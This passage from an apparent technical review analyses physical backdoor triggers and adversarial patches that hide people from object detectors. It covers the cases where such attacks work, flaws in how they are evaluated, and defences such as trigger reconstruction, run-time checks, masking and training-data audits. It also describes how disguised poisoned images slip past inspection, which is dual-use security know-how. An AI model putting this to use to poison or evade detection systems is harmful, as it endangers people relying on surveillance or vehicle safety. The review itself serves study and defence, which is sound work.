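| Square, triangle or glasses, Xue and colleagues | Face recogniser | "Complex" photographs | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Rigid | 75–82 | Not given |
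| Mud, Zhang and colleagues | Lane detector | Robot runs | Not varied | Camera level or tilted 30° | 100 or 1,000 lux | Flat sticker or dirty lens, 1 km/h | 75–95 of runs | 5–10 of runs on a clean road |
| Reflective plate, Chaturvedi and colleagues | Four LiDAR-based detectors | Real recordings | Close, medium, far | Behind, left, right | Sensor's own laser | Rigid | 90–96 | Not given |
| Warm object, *Physical Backdoor* | Thermal detectors | Real thermal footage | Not given | Not given | Air at 30–32 °C | Not given | Up to 98 | Not given |

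These percentages can't be ranked against each other because they measure different events, such as a robot leaving its lane, a LiDAR bounding box shrinking or a detector missing a person. Also, only Qian and colleagues measured how often an unpoisoned detector missed the same target.

Their rendered scenes are also the only backdoor test here that varies distance, angle and light separately for the same trigger and detector. The robust detector's lowest scores were 79% when distance varied, 58% when indoor light varied and 29% when angle varied. That order partly reflects the ranges tested, because a 60-degree turn takes the print two thirds of the way to edge-on, where it can't be seen, while 12 m is not close to any comparable limit.

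### Distance

One real video clip in *CIS-BA* varies only distance. The person with the umbrella faces the camera indoors and moves between 1 m and 17 m from it. The worst of the four results was 96.37%, or 28 failures in 780 frames. If the person covered the 16 m once at a steady pace, 28 frames correspond to about 0.6 m, so the backdoor worked beyond 16 m even if every failure came at the far end.

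*CIS-BA* contrasts this with a 10 m limit for the T-shirt, but 10 m is only the farthest distance Ma and colleagues filmed. Two of their three detectors never found the wearer in the clips that reached that distance, so nobody knows at what distance the shirt would have failed.

Adversarial patches lose their effect at shorter distances. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed an optimised pattern on a shirt and tested it against YOLOv2, an older one-stage detector. It worked well up to 4 m, but beyond 7 m the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed printed patches at distances up to 9 m. The detector's average precision on people rose from 60% to 85% as distance increased, so the patches hid fewer of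 them. People are usually harder to detect when they appear smaller, so the 25-point rise probably understates how much the patches weakened.

Fine detail may explain much of the difference. Xu and colleagues' sharper pattern succeeded on 82% of digitally edited frames but only 51% of frames with the real shirt. A smoother pattern succeeded on 74% and 57%, respectively. The camera evidently lost some of the detail that the sharper pattern depended on. An umbrella or a blue shirt has a large, plain area that stays visible for longer.

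The range of trigger sizes in training probably matters too. Xu and colleagues varied the scale of their pattern from half to double, equivalent to a fourfold range of distances. The umbrella photographs came from a large collection of everyday scenes and probably covered a wider range. None of these studies tested a plain trigger and a detailed one on the same detector, so it is hard to tell the effects of trigger detail and size range apart.

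### Angle

For prints on the chest, the isolated tests of angle agree fairly well. The adversarial T-shirt worked within 20 degrees of head-on and lost much of its effect at 30 degrees. The rendered face dropped to 75% at 30 degrees. Zheng and colleagues' photographs covered angles from −90 to 90 degrees. Defended detectors had 30–50% lower average precision within 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles, so the patches were most effective there.

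Narrowing alone cannot explain a large loss at 30 degrees, because a flat print still looks 87% as wide at that angle. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to part of the pattern turning out of sight. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If a chest were a cylinder 30 cm across, a print 30 cm wide would wrap around about 115 degrees of it. A 30-degree turn would bring the print's far edge almost edge-on to the camera, and a 60-degree turn would hide about a quarter of the print. Real chests are flatter, but arms and loose cloth can cover more of the print.

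The umbrella avoids this problem, and its ASR stayed above 95% through a full turn in the *CIS-BA* clip that isolates angle.

The results for the bear T-shirt are harder to reconcile with those for the other prints. In a clip where the wearer turns by 150 degrees, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 89% of counted frames and the other two detectors did so in all of them. Judging by the published percentages, Ma and colleagues seem to have left out frames in which the bear was hidden, which may explain much of the disagreement. Their detectors were also trained on photographs of real people, whereas Qian's pasted face was always flat, and the shirt's blue colour remains visible when the bear is squeezed. Separate scores for 0–30, 30–60 and 60–90 degrees would show how much of the difference remains when hidden views are excluded.

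### Deformation and thin-plate splines

The only direct test of deformation used an adversarial patch. Xu and colleagues filmed people walking in a shirt printed with a checkerboard and used software to find its corners in each frame, which showed how each part of the cloth moved. They extended these movements to the whole print with a thin-plate spline, a smooth warp that bends as little as possible between the corners.

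In simplified notation, the spline moves a point $(x, y)$ on the print in one direction by

$$\Delta(x,y) = a_0 + a_1x + a_2y + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,U(r_i), \qquad U(r) = r^2\log r$$

where $r_i$ is the distance from the point to the $i$th checkerboard corner. The terms with $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ shift, stretch or slant the whole print evenly. The sum adds the bending, with a weight $c_i$ for each corner. Software chooses the weights so that the corners land where the camera saw them. It does this once for horizontal movement and once for vertical movement.

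This reproduces ripples and stretching well, but it does not model one piece of cloth covering another, such as a deep fold that hides half the print.

The researchers then optimised a pattern to keep its wearer hidden across many of these warps and changes in size, brightness, blur and printed colour. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the attack succeeded.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, edited video | YOLOv2, real shirt | Faster R-CNN, edited video | Faster R-CNN, real shirt |
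|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patch designed for cardboard | 24 | 18 | 22 | 14 |
| New method without splines | 48 | 37 | 34 | 26 |
| New method with splines | 74 | 57 | 61 | 47 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 57% for their shirt against 18% for the earlier patch. That patch was made without splines, but its design also differed in other ways. The middle row isolates the gain from splines, which is still large at 20 points on YOLOv2 and 21 on Faster R-CNN.

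The benefit varied with posture. With the person facing a camera 1 to 2 m away, the splines raised ASR from 27% to 53% for crouching and from 52% to 63% for running in place, but only from 26% to 32% for sitting. The researchers attribute the sitting result to the larger hidden area in that posture, as expected, since the warp cannot hide cloth.

*Making an Invisibility Cloak (2019)* also tested adversarial patterns printed on shirts, but found that adding thin-plate warps to the optimisation made the results worse. The pattern did worse even on edited images, so the paper suspects that the warps made it too difficult to optimise. Xu and colleagues may have found otherwise because they took their warps from a real shirt in motion. Arbitrary warps could make the optimisation harder without resembling the folds in the test.

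The same researchers found that FCOS, a one-stage detector, was vulnerable to printed posters but fairly robust against shirts. They suggest this is because a patterned shirt looks more like the clothing in the detector's training data. A pattern may therefore score lower on a shirt than on a poster for reasons other than folding.

None of the backdoor studies covered here compares a flat print with the same print on a moving body. Ma and colleagues had less need to simulate folds because their training photographs already contained them. Folds or hidden cloth may explain YOLOv4's low score in the clip where the wearer gets up and sits down, but they did not affect the other two detectors, which were trained on the same photographs.

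### Movement

None of the studies filmed the same trigger at several measured speeds. Qian and colleagues tested blur, one effect of movement, separately, but only on edited images. The footage of road signs covers driving speeds from 30 to 80 km/h, but the published success rates combine all these speeds.

The closest test with real cloth comes from the adversarial T-shirt study, where running in place gave the highest ASR of the three postures, almost twice that of sitting. The runner's shirt shook, but the print faced the camera and stayed in view. This suggests that at 1 to 2 m, hiding part of this pattern was much more harmful to the attack than shaking it. The result may not hold farther away or for someone running across the view.

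The recordings also favour the trigger, because most of them come from recent phones. A surveillance camera recording 15 frames per second in dim light could leave its shutter open for up to a fifteenth of a second, four times the limit for a phone at 60 frames per second. Someone crossing the view at 1.5 m per second moves 10 cm in that time, which blurs a 30 cm print by a third of its width, compared with at most a twelfth on the phone. High scores on phone footage are therefore weak evidence that a trigger would work on such a camera.

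### Light

One T-shirt attack worked better indoors, and the other worked better outdoors. The adversarial T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to more variable outdoor conditions, including changes in light. The bear T-shirt averaged 90.5% indoors and 99.3% outdoors on YOLOv3, an increase that Ma and colleagues attribute to better light.

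Neither comparison isolates light. In Ma's indoor clips, the wearer turns or gets up from a chair, while in most outdoor clips people walk towards or away from the camera. YOLOv3's lowest indoor score came from the clip with a full turn, so angle could account for much of the effect the researchers attribute to light.

In experiments that changed only the light, triggers usually worked less well with too much light than with too little. The rendered face hid its wearer in 88% of the darkest indoor images and 58% of the brightest. Zheng and colleagues found that patches became less effective as the light increased across five levels. The attack on the muddy-road robot also did slightly worse at 1,000 lux than at 100, but only by one or two runs out of 20.

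Camera exposure could explain why these results differ from Ma's good scores in sunshine. A phone shortens its exposure in bright light, so an evenly lit shirt in a sunny courtyard need not look washed out. If the virtual camera kept its exposure fixed, brighter lamps would have overexposed the print more than they would with a phone.

Another possible explanation for the patch result is that detectors find people more easily in good light, with or without a patch. That would raise average precision even if the patch worked as well as before. Photographing the same people without patches at each light level would separate the two effects. Only the robot experiment in the table reports light in lux, so nobody can check whether "bright" meant the same thing in any two of the others.

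Qian and colleagues also trained detectors on one kind of variation at a time: distance, rotation, brightness or random noise. These methods, taken from attacks on image classifiers, reached only 17% to 24% on undisturbed pasted images, compared with 86% for triggers scaled to each person. When the researchers changed colour saturation, the detector trained on brightness scored 14% to 15%, about the same as the one trained on distance. The brightness-trained detector had hardly learned a backdoor even on undisturbed images, so its low score is not good evidence that brightness training is useless.

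### Are backdoors more robust than patches?

Ma and colleagues compare published success rates to support their claim that backdoors are more robust. Their backdoor succeeded 90.5% of the time indoors and 99.3% outdoors on YOLOv3, compared with 64% indoors and 47% outdoors for the adversarial T-shirt on YOLOv2. They acknowledge that the test videos differ and call the comparison qualitative.

Some of the differences favour the patch. The patches were tested on YOLOv2, which they fool more easily than YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. In digital tests by Zheng and colleagues, the average precision on people carrying patches was 22% on YOLOv2, 28% on YOLOv3 and 40% on YOLOv4. Xu and colleagues also ignored any box with a confidence below 0.7, which makes it easier for a person to go undetected than a lower threshold would. Another difference favours the trigger, because Ma and colleagues appear to have removed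 frames in which it was out of sight. The gap under the same rules is hard to estimate, but a difference of 26 to 52 points is unlikely to come entirely from how detections were counted.

A more basic difference is that Ma and colleagues trained their detectors to ignore the shirt, whereas a patch designer has to fool a detector that hasn't been tampered with. The backdoor should therefore work under more conditions, but the attacker must first gain access to the model or its training data, which a comparison of robustness alone doesn't account for.

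Not every backdoor is robust, either. Qian's printed face averaged 60% on video, barely above the adversarial T-shirt's 57%, and Qian's baseline backdoor averaged 8%, below the old cardboard patch's 18%. The large gap in Ma's table therefore depends on which backdoor and which patch are compared. These figures, too, come from different videos, so they don't prove that the two kinds of attack are equally robust.

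Patches also depend heavily on the detector. In digital tests by Xu and colleagues, patterns optimised for one detector succeeded on only 10% to 13% of frames with another. For a fair comparison, researchers would therefore use a clean and a backdoored copy of the same detector, and optimise the patch against the clean copy. The same people would walk the same routes in both shirts, and the researchers would count frames by the same rules.

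### Thousands of frames from a few clips

The roughly 11,400 frames in the 17 staged T-shirt clips are not independent trials, because neighbouring frames are so alike that if the backdoor works in one, it will almost certainly work in the next.

A standard formula estimates how many independent observations the frames are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ the number per clip, and $\rho$ the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same clip. When $\rho$ is 0, the outcomes are unrelated and every frame is an independent observation, whereas a value of 1 means that each clip succeeds or fails as a whole. With 17 clips of about 671 frames each, the 11,400 frames are equivalent to about 168 independent observations if $\rho$ is 0.1, 34 if it is 0.5, and 17 if it is 1.

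None of the three one-stage detectors found the wearer in any frame of the three car-park clips in which the wearer walks towards the camera. The clips last 35 seconds and contain about 2,100 frames. If every frame counted as an independent trial, the trigger's failure rate for each detector would be below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. Counting each clip as a single trial raises that upper bound to 63%. The appropriate bound lies between these figures, since each clip covers a range of sizes and brightness levels but shows only one walk up the ramp.

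Scores also vary between clips for unrecorded reasons. Before Ma and colleagues added 50 training images, YOLOv3 scored 99.7% and 70% on two of those clips, even though both have the same listed distance, angle, brightness and number of people. More frames from either clip would not have revealed this difference, so the number of clips matters too. The real-shirt test by Xu and colleagues, with 928 frames from 24 videos, covers more separate occasions than the 17,000 umbrella frames from nine videos.

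Training adds another source of variation. With the T-shirt group's random sets of 20 poisoned images, one detector averaged 59% and another 94%. Testing one trained detector on more video would not show how the next one would perform.

### Detections over time

The bear T-shirt had an ASR of 96.86% against YOLOv3 in a 14-second outdoor clip. At 60 frames per second, the clip has 840 frames, so the detector found the wearer in about 26 of them, or 25 if the researchers counted only 797 frames, as the published percentages suggest. The ASR does not show when those detections happened.

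If they were evenly spaced, the wearer would never have stayed hidden for much more than half a second, but if they all came at the end, it would have been 13.6 seconds straight.

Many video systems use a tracker, which links detections from different frames into one person's path. Between detections, it uses the person's previous position and speed to estimate where they are. If a tracker keeps a path for one second after the last detection, evenly spaced detections about half a second apart could preserve the path through the whole clip, even though the detector missed the person in nearly 97% of frames.

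Starting a path can be harder because some trackers wait for several detections in a row, to avoid creating a person from a single false box. If the 26 detections were independent and the tracker needed three in a row, the chance of a path starting at any point in the 14 seconds would be only about 3%. If the detections came in one burst of nearly half a second, a path would start easily. Bursts are more likely than independent detections because the outcomes of neighbouring frames are correlated.

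An alarm may need fewer detections than a tracker. If one detection is enough, and detections occur independently at the same rate, there is an 85% chance of an alarm within the first second. A single saved picture could also be enough for a guard who reviews the recording later. Designers usually require more than one detection to limit false alarms, so a backdoor's effect depends on the number required as well as on the detector.

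A moderate ASR can be just as misleading, because it can understate the threat. Someone whose backdoor works in 60% of frames might stay hidden the whole time they face the camera and become visible only after turning away. Such a backdoor could matter more to a security system than one with an ASR of 95% that fails briefly every half second.

### A better protocol

Two recent patch studies organise their tests around the physical factors. In one, Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of patch at 3, 6 and 9 m, at angles from −90 to 90 degrees and at five light levels. The range is useful, but they took only 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch. Testing every combination of distance and light level takes 15 frames per angle, so 18 frames are too few to do this at even two angles.

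Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tested a smaller but more complete grid of distances and angles. A person wearing a 24 cm square patch stood 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera, at −30, 0 and 30 degrees, with 20 runs for each of the nine combinations. The patch worked better at 1 and 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, and most consistently when the person faced the camera.

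However, their distances are much too short for most surveillance cameras or cars. At 0.5 m, the camera assumed in the earlier distance table covers a width of only 0.7 m, so the image would show little more than a torso. Twenty runs are also too few to rank two conditions that differ by five points, though they are enough to identify a large drop. For example, 18 successes out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 70% to 97%.

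A backdoor test could combine Zheng's range with the repeated runs of Yan and colleagues. It would start from one reference condition, such as a person standing 4 m away and facing the camera in even light of a measured brightness, and then change one factor at a time. With five distances, five angles, four light levels, three shapes of cloth and three speeds, this requires 16 conditions including the reference, or 320 runs at 20 per condition. Testing every combination would require 18,000 runs.

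Some factors interact, and changing one at a time would miss that. A small print may work when it faces the camera, and a large one may work on a turned body, but a small print on a turned body may fail. Completing the grid of five distances and five angles would add 16 conditions and another 320 runs. At ten seconds each, all 640 runs would produce less than two hours of footage. Most of the work would be arranging the scenes and labelling the frames.

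Researchers could isolate deformation by photographing the same shirt stretched over a flat board and then worn by someone standing, and later sitting and crouching, with distance, angle and light kept the same. Xu and colleagues' posture tests combine the effects of folded and hidden cloth. Labelling how much of the print is visible in each photo would help to separate them.

Every condition also needs a clean miss rate from an unpoisoned detector on the same frames. If $a$ is the ASR and $m$ the clean miss rate, and the backdoored detector also misses everything that the clean one misses, the share of otherwise detectable frames that the backdoor hides is

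$$\frac{a-m}{1-m}$$

In one of Qian's rooftop videos, the detector with the baseline backdoor missed the wearer in 3.47% of frames, and the unpoisoned detector missed them in 2.56%. By this formula, the backdoor hid the wearer in only about 0.9% of the frames in which the unpoisoned detector would have found them.

A second person in ordinary clothes provides another check. In their digital tests, Xu and colleagues counted a frame as a successful attack only if the detector missed the person in the adversarial shirt and found the other person, so a dark or blurred frame in which it found nobody did not count. They also reported that their detectors found more than 97% of people in normal clothing.

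Researchers should decide which frames to exclude before they see the results, and report how many they exclude. For a shirt with a print on the front, they could give one attack success rate for frames where the print is visible and another for all frames.

The results should appear clip by clip, with the ASR and the longest undetected run in seconds. For a vehicle, the distance at which the detector first finds the person would also be useful. Frame-by-frame outcomes would let other researchers apply their own tracker or alarm settings. Researchers could measure undetected runs and clean miss rates without new filming by using *TransCAB*'s collection of about 11,350 frames, which the T-shirt group has released.

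## Defences against triggers whose appearance changes

Researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and for triggers edited into the image. Dunnett and colleagues describe backdoors in object detection as "relatively unexplored" by comparison. Physical triggers are even harder to defend against because their appearance changes. A digital square is the same block of pixels in every picture, so a defender can search for one pattern that has the same effect everywhere. The bear print on the shop-bought shirt shrinks with distance and narrows as the wearer turns, so no single block of pixels matches it in every picture.

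Wenger and colleagues tested four existing defences, including Neural Cleanse, on face recognisers with worn accessories as triggers. They found all four ineffective and concluded that physical objects break the defences' assumptions. Several later attack papers report similar failures. Doan and colleagues call the defences they tried on road signs and cars "ill-equipped". *FIGhost* (2025), which marks traffic signs with fluorescent ink, found several defences ineffective, and *Phantom* reports that its overlapping-object trigger still works against existing defences. The people who ran these tests had also built the attacks, so they had little reason to tune a defence until it worked.

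Variation in a trigger's appearance can also help the defender, because a backdoor that responds to many views of its trigger can be activated by many patterns, and a search has to find only one. For example, hats and headbands often activated Wenger's bandana backdoor. Whether a defence copes with a changing trigger therefore depends on what the defence assumes.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

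*Neural Cleanse* (2019) needs only the finished classifier and some clean images. For each class, software searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class. In simplified notation, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\; y_t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $y_t$ is the class under suspicion and $p$ is the pattern. The mask $m$ sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty.

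*Neural Cleanse* searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to that class. Most classes need a pattern that covers much of the image, but a small one is enough for the attacker's class because the model learned during training to associate a trigger with it. The model is therefore suspect if one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others. *Neural Cleanse* reports experiments on digits, road signs and faces, and offers three remedies: rejecting inputs that contain the reconstructed trigger, removing neurons from the model, and retraining the model to unlearn the trigger.

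*ODSCAN*, a scanner for detectors, extends the idea by treating a disappearance as a misclassification into "background". A detector with 20 classes then has 21 labels including background, so a scanner that tried every change from one label to another would need 420 separate searches. With COCO's 80 classes, it would need 6,480.

Django, another method for detectors, adds random patterns to clean images and adjusts the patterns until they cause the suspected error. It flags the model if the resulting pattern is unusually small. Ma and colleagues did not run Django against their T-shirt, but they argue that it would fail because Django's evaluation used only a fixed polygon as the trigger. *CIS-BA* lists Django among three defences that its umbrella backdoor evades, but supports this with an argument about Django's assumptions and gives no test result.

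The size test looks like the bigger obstacle to detecting natural triggers. A print 0.3 m wide covers about a tenth of the box around a person 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide, and the whole blue shirt covers over a third. The squares that Dunnett and colleagues pasted onto road signs covered about 1%. A search might well find a pattern that hides people but not flag it, because covering a third of a person can also hide them from a clean detector.

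The argument about the umbrella is also weaker than it sounds. The detector receives only pixels, so a search that could alter a large enough area might produce something that the detector treats as an umbrella. Running Django on the two backdoors would settle both questions.

### Checking each image at run time

Detector Cleanse checks pictures as they arrive, so it doesn't have to reconstruct anything. It overlays pieces of other objects on each detected object and records how the class probabilities change. On a clean object the probabilities should vary as the pieces change. The check measures their spread with entropy,

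$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.06, while an even split gives 0.69. If a trigger forces the label "stop sign" whatever the software overlays, the entropy stays unusually low. For a disappearance it should be unusually high. The check flags any picture whose entropy falls outside the range found on clean data.

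*CIS-BA* tested this on 30 triggered samples. The check flagged five of the 30 (16.7%) when the backdoor changed the person's label and one of the 30 (3.3%) when it hid the person. The sample is small, but the true detection rates are unlikely to exceed about 35% and 17%, respectively. Widening the range that counts as abnormal and overlaying more pieces did not make detection effective.

This is the clearest measured failure of a detector defence against a trigger that also worked on video. However, *CIS-BA* does not say whether the 30 samples came from its videos or from COCO photographs. It also does not report testing the defence on an ordinary pasted patch, which would have shown whether it was working properly under these settings. *CIS-BA* suggests that the overlaid pieces disrupted the relation between person and umbrella, so the backdoor stopped responding and left no anomaly for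 the defence to detect. If so, the result does not apply directly to a shirt.

Ma and colleagues expect the check to fail against their shirt as well, because it assumes that the trigger doesn't change and that it dominates the detector's output. The check seems to require only that the trigger dominate the output. Overlays reveal a trigger that keeps its effect when its surroundings change, and the shirt's high success rates across many scenes suggest that the shirt does this. A cloaked person poses a more practical difficulty, because the detector's final output contains no box for them. A check that starts from the final boxes would have nothing to test, so it would have to examine the weaker candidate boxes too.

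*CIS-BA* also examined saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect the output. A small pasted trigger often appears as one intense spot. With the umbrella backdoor, the influence spread naturally over the person and the umbrella when the label changed, and no region stood out when the person vanished. The researchers judged this by eye from example images, so the maps illustrate the problem but do not measure it.

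### Masking half the picture at a time

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), a method designed for adversarial patches, aims to make hidden objects reappear without first deciding whether a trigger is present. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the picture. At each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps the sides. Wherever the patch is, some of these masked pictures should contain part of the object without the patch. If a person has a print on the chest, for example, blanking out everything above the waist removes the print but leaves the legs visible.

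The software then merges the results. In one example, the detector finds a motorbike in the full picture and in eight masked ones, and the software discards the eight boxes from the masked pictures as duplicates. When a patch hides the motorbike in the full picture, the detector still finds it in three masked ones. Those three boxes match no box from the full picture, so the software combines them into one box and reports it.

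For a given object and patch size, Xiang and colleagues can calculate whether their method, ObjectSeeker, is guaranteed to detect the object despite any patch of that size. The best earlier method, DetectorGuard, could guarantee detection of about 30% of objects in PASCAL VOC and 10% in COCO, even when the patch covered only 1% of the picture and was far from the object. ObjectSeeker raised the guaranteed share by roughly 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the test, and lowered ordinary performance by about 1%.

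Here, an object counts as detected if a box of the right class covers enough of it. A box around the lower 40% of a person could count, although its IoU with the whole person would be at most 0.4, which is a miss under the T-shirt study's criterion. A box around the legs may be enough to set off an alarm or make a car brake.

The guarantee assumes that the detector works normally once the patch is gone. A detector whose training may have been tampered with might not, so the guarantee does not extend to backdoors. Masking might still help against them. The bear shirt hardly ever hid its wearer when the bear was out of view, so masking the bear could also reveal the wearer, if the detector can recognise a person from the parts that remain. Masking might also work on the umbrella, since covering everything above a horizontal line just below it would leave most of the person in view. *CIS-BA*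 did not test this.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. With ten vertical and ten horizontal lines, the detector runs on 40 masked pictures and the original, which means 41 times per frame, or 1,230 times a second on video at 30 frames per second. Ma and colleagues reasonably consider this impractical for self-driving cars and live pedestrian detection. The defence would be more practical for a camera system that checked one frame every few seconds.

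Ma and colleagues also say that ObjectSeeker becomes ineffective when several people wear the trigger shirt. Xiang and colleagues designed it mainly for a single patch. An adversarial patch can affect objects elsewhere in the picture, so if there are several, one mask has to remove them all while leaving the victim visible. But the bear shirt hides only its wearer, and the detectors still found the people nearby. ObjectSeeker can use a different mask for each person, so masking one wearer's print might reveal that wearer even if another trigger shirt remained in view. The claimed limit is therefore doubtful for Ma and colleagues' own trigger, though more plausible for the thermal triggers that hide any object within a certain range. Ma and colleagues tested none of this.

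### Screening the training images

An attack that relies on poisoned images leaves evidence in the training data. In a cloaking attack, the evidence is a person without a bounding box. Ma and colleagues note that auditing the data takes a lot of work, because each image may contain many objects, and that a few missing boxes can pass for ordinary labelling mistakes.

How much a random check would find depends on the poisoning rate. If $P$ of $N$ images are poisoned and someone inspects $n$ of them, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned image is roughly

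$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{P}$$

With the 552 poisoned images in the main T-shirt study, a random check of 100 images would include at least one about 98% of the time. With the 20 in *TransCAB*, the same check would include one 13% of the time, and the inspector would have to check about 1,500 images to raise the chance to 90%. The inspector must also notice that the missing box in a poisoned image matters.

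Software could do most of this work. A detector trained on other data could search every training image for people and list those without a box. Unpoisoned detectors miss few people in plain view, so this one would probably list most of the people an attacker had left unboxed. It would also list many people the annotators had missed by accident. A reviewer could then look for a pattern, such as dozens of unboxed people in the same shirt. None of the T-shirt or umbrella studies tested such an audit.

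*TransCAB* used disguised images to get past inspection. At full size, the trigger wearer is absent and all the boxes are correct, but the wearer appears when the training software shrinks the picture to the detector's input size. The researchers tested an existing detection tool on 34 disguised images and 34 benign ones. The tool can compare each picture with a copy that has been shrunk and re-enlarged, compare it with a filtered copy, or look for traces of tampering in its frequencies.

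| Check | Measure | Disguised images accepted (%) | Benign images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge | Pixel difference, default threshold | 38.2 | 17.6 |
| Shrink and enlarge | Pixel difference, adjusted threshold | 44.1 | 0 |
| Shrink and enlarge | Structural similarity | 76.4 | 17.6 |
| Filter | Pixel difference | 100 | 0 |
| Filter | Structural similarity | 100 | 0 |
| Frequency traces | Bright points in the spectrum | 29.4 | 55.9 |

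*TransCAB* calls the error rates unacceptable. That is fair for filtering, which caught nothing, but too harsh for the adjusted threshold, which caught 19 of the 34 disguised images and rejected no benign ones. An attacker who supplied 20 such images would need all of them to escape, because one confirmed case would be reason to distrust everything from that supplier. If each image had a 44% chance of escaping, all 20 doing so would be extremely unlikely. The false alarm rate is uncertain, because no errors in 34 benign images is compatible with a true rate of about 8%, which would mean nearly 1,200 false alarms in a training set of 14,041. The researchers also chose this threshold themselves, so it may do worse on new images.

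The disguise is easier to defeat than to detect. According to *TransCAB*, shrinking each picture to a random intermediate size before the final one disrupts the attack, and so does using an unusual input size. The paper reports that random resizing worked in experiments, but it gives no figures. Inspecting the pictures after resizing should also help, because the inspector would see what the detector sees.

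These measures affect only the disguise. In the main T-shirt study, the wearer had no bounding box but was clearly visible at every image size, so resizing would not have helped and only an audit of the labels could have exposed the attack.

### Retraining and a second view

Further training on trusted data can weaken an undetected backdoor, as it did with CenterNet. After retraining, that backdoor still worked perfectly in the clips filmed within 2 m, so tests of whether retraining has worked should include close views.

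*Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) proposes a more targeted repair. The method looks for parts of a detector whose outputs conflict, such as the steps that propose and classify regions. It resets the part that seems responsible, then retrains the detector on a small set of clean images. The paper reports that this finds and removes backdoors in several detectors. YOLO and CenterNet have no separate proposal step, so they would require comparing other parts. The Faster R-CNN that learned to treat the shirt's wearer as background would be a good physical test, since the researchers deliberately altered the training of its proposal step.

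A second detector can catch what the first one misses. In the T-shirt results, a system that ran YOLOv3 alongside Faster R-CNN and kept every person either one found would have missed the wearer in at most 14% of frames on average, the rate for Faster R-CNN alone, even though both had trained on poisoned images. It would also have kept both detectors' false boxes. Most of this protection would be lost if the attacker controlled the training of both, because Faster R-CNN then missed the wearer nearly as often as YOLOv3 did. A detector from another supplier, trained on other data, would be safer than a different design trained on the same images.

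A second camera on the opposite wall could help, even with the same detector. It would show the bear shirt from behind, and the detector would probably find a wearer it had missed in the first camera's view. A second camera would not help against the umbrella, which worked from every direction.

A different kind of sensor would remove some triggers altogether, since a shirt print barely shows up on a thermal camera. The only relevant physical result is for the reflective plate, which completely hid the car far less often when the detector combined LiDAR with a camera than when it used LiDAR alone. Both detectors were trained on poisoned data, but they also differed in other ways, so the camera may not account for the whole difference.

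### Evidence of use outside research

Researchers built all the physical backdoors described above to study them. Their results show that such attacks can work, but not that anyone has used one against a real system.

*TransCAB* lists outsourced labelling, volunteer contributions, pictures collected from the web and malicious insiders as ways for poisoned images to enter a training set. Its example is FLIC, a collection of pictures of people, which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled. FLIC's curators then rejected some pictures, such as those in which something blocked the person or the person faced well away from the camera. This check improves quality, but it isn't designed to find deliberate omissions.

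A real case would also be hard to recognise. When a detector misses someone, its log contains no box for that person and so no sign of the failure. Clean detectors miss people too, so a single failure would look ordinary. An investigator would need the original footage, the exact version of the detector and an independent detector to compare it with. Many operators may keep only the detections, in which case a lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that none had occurred.
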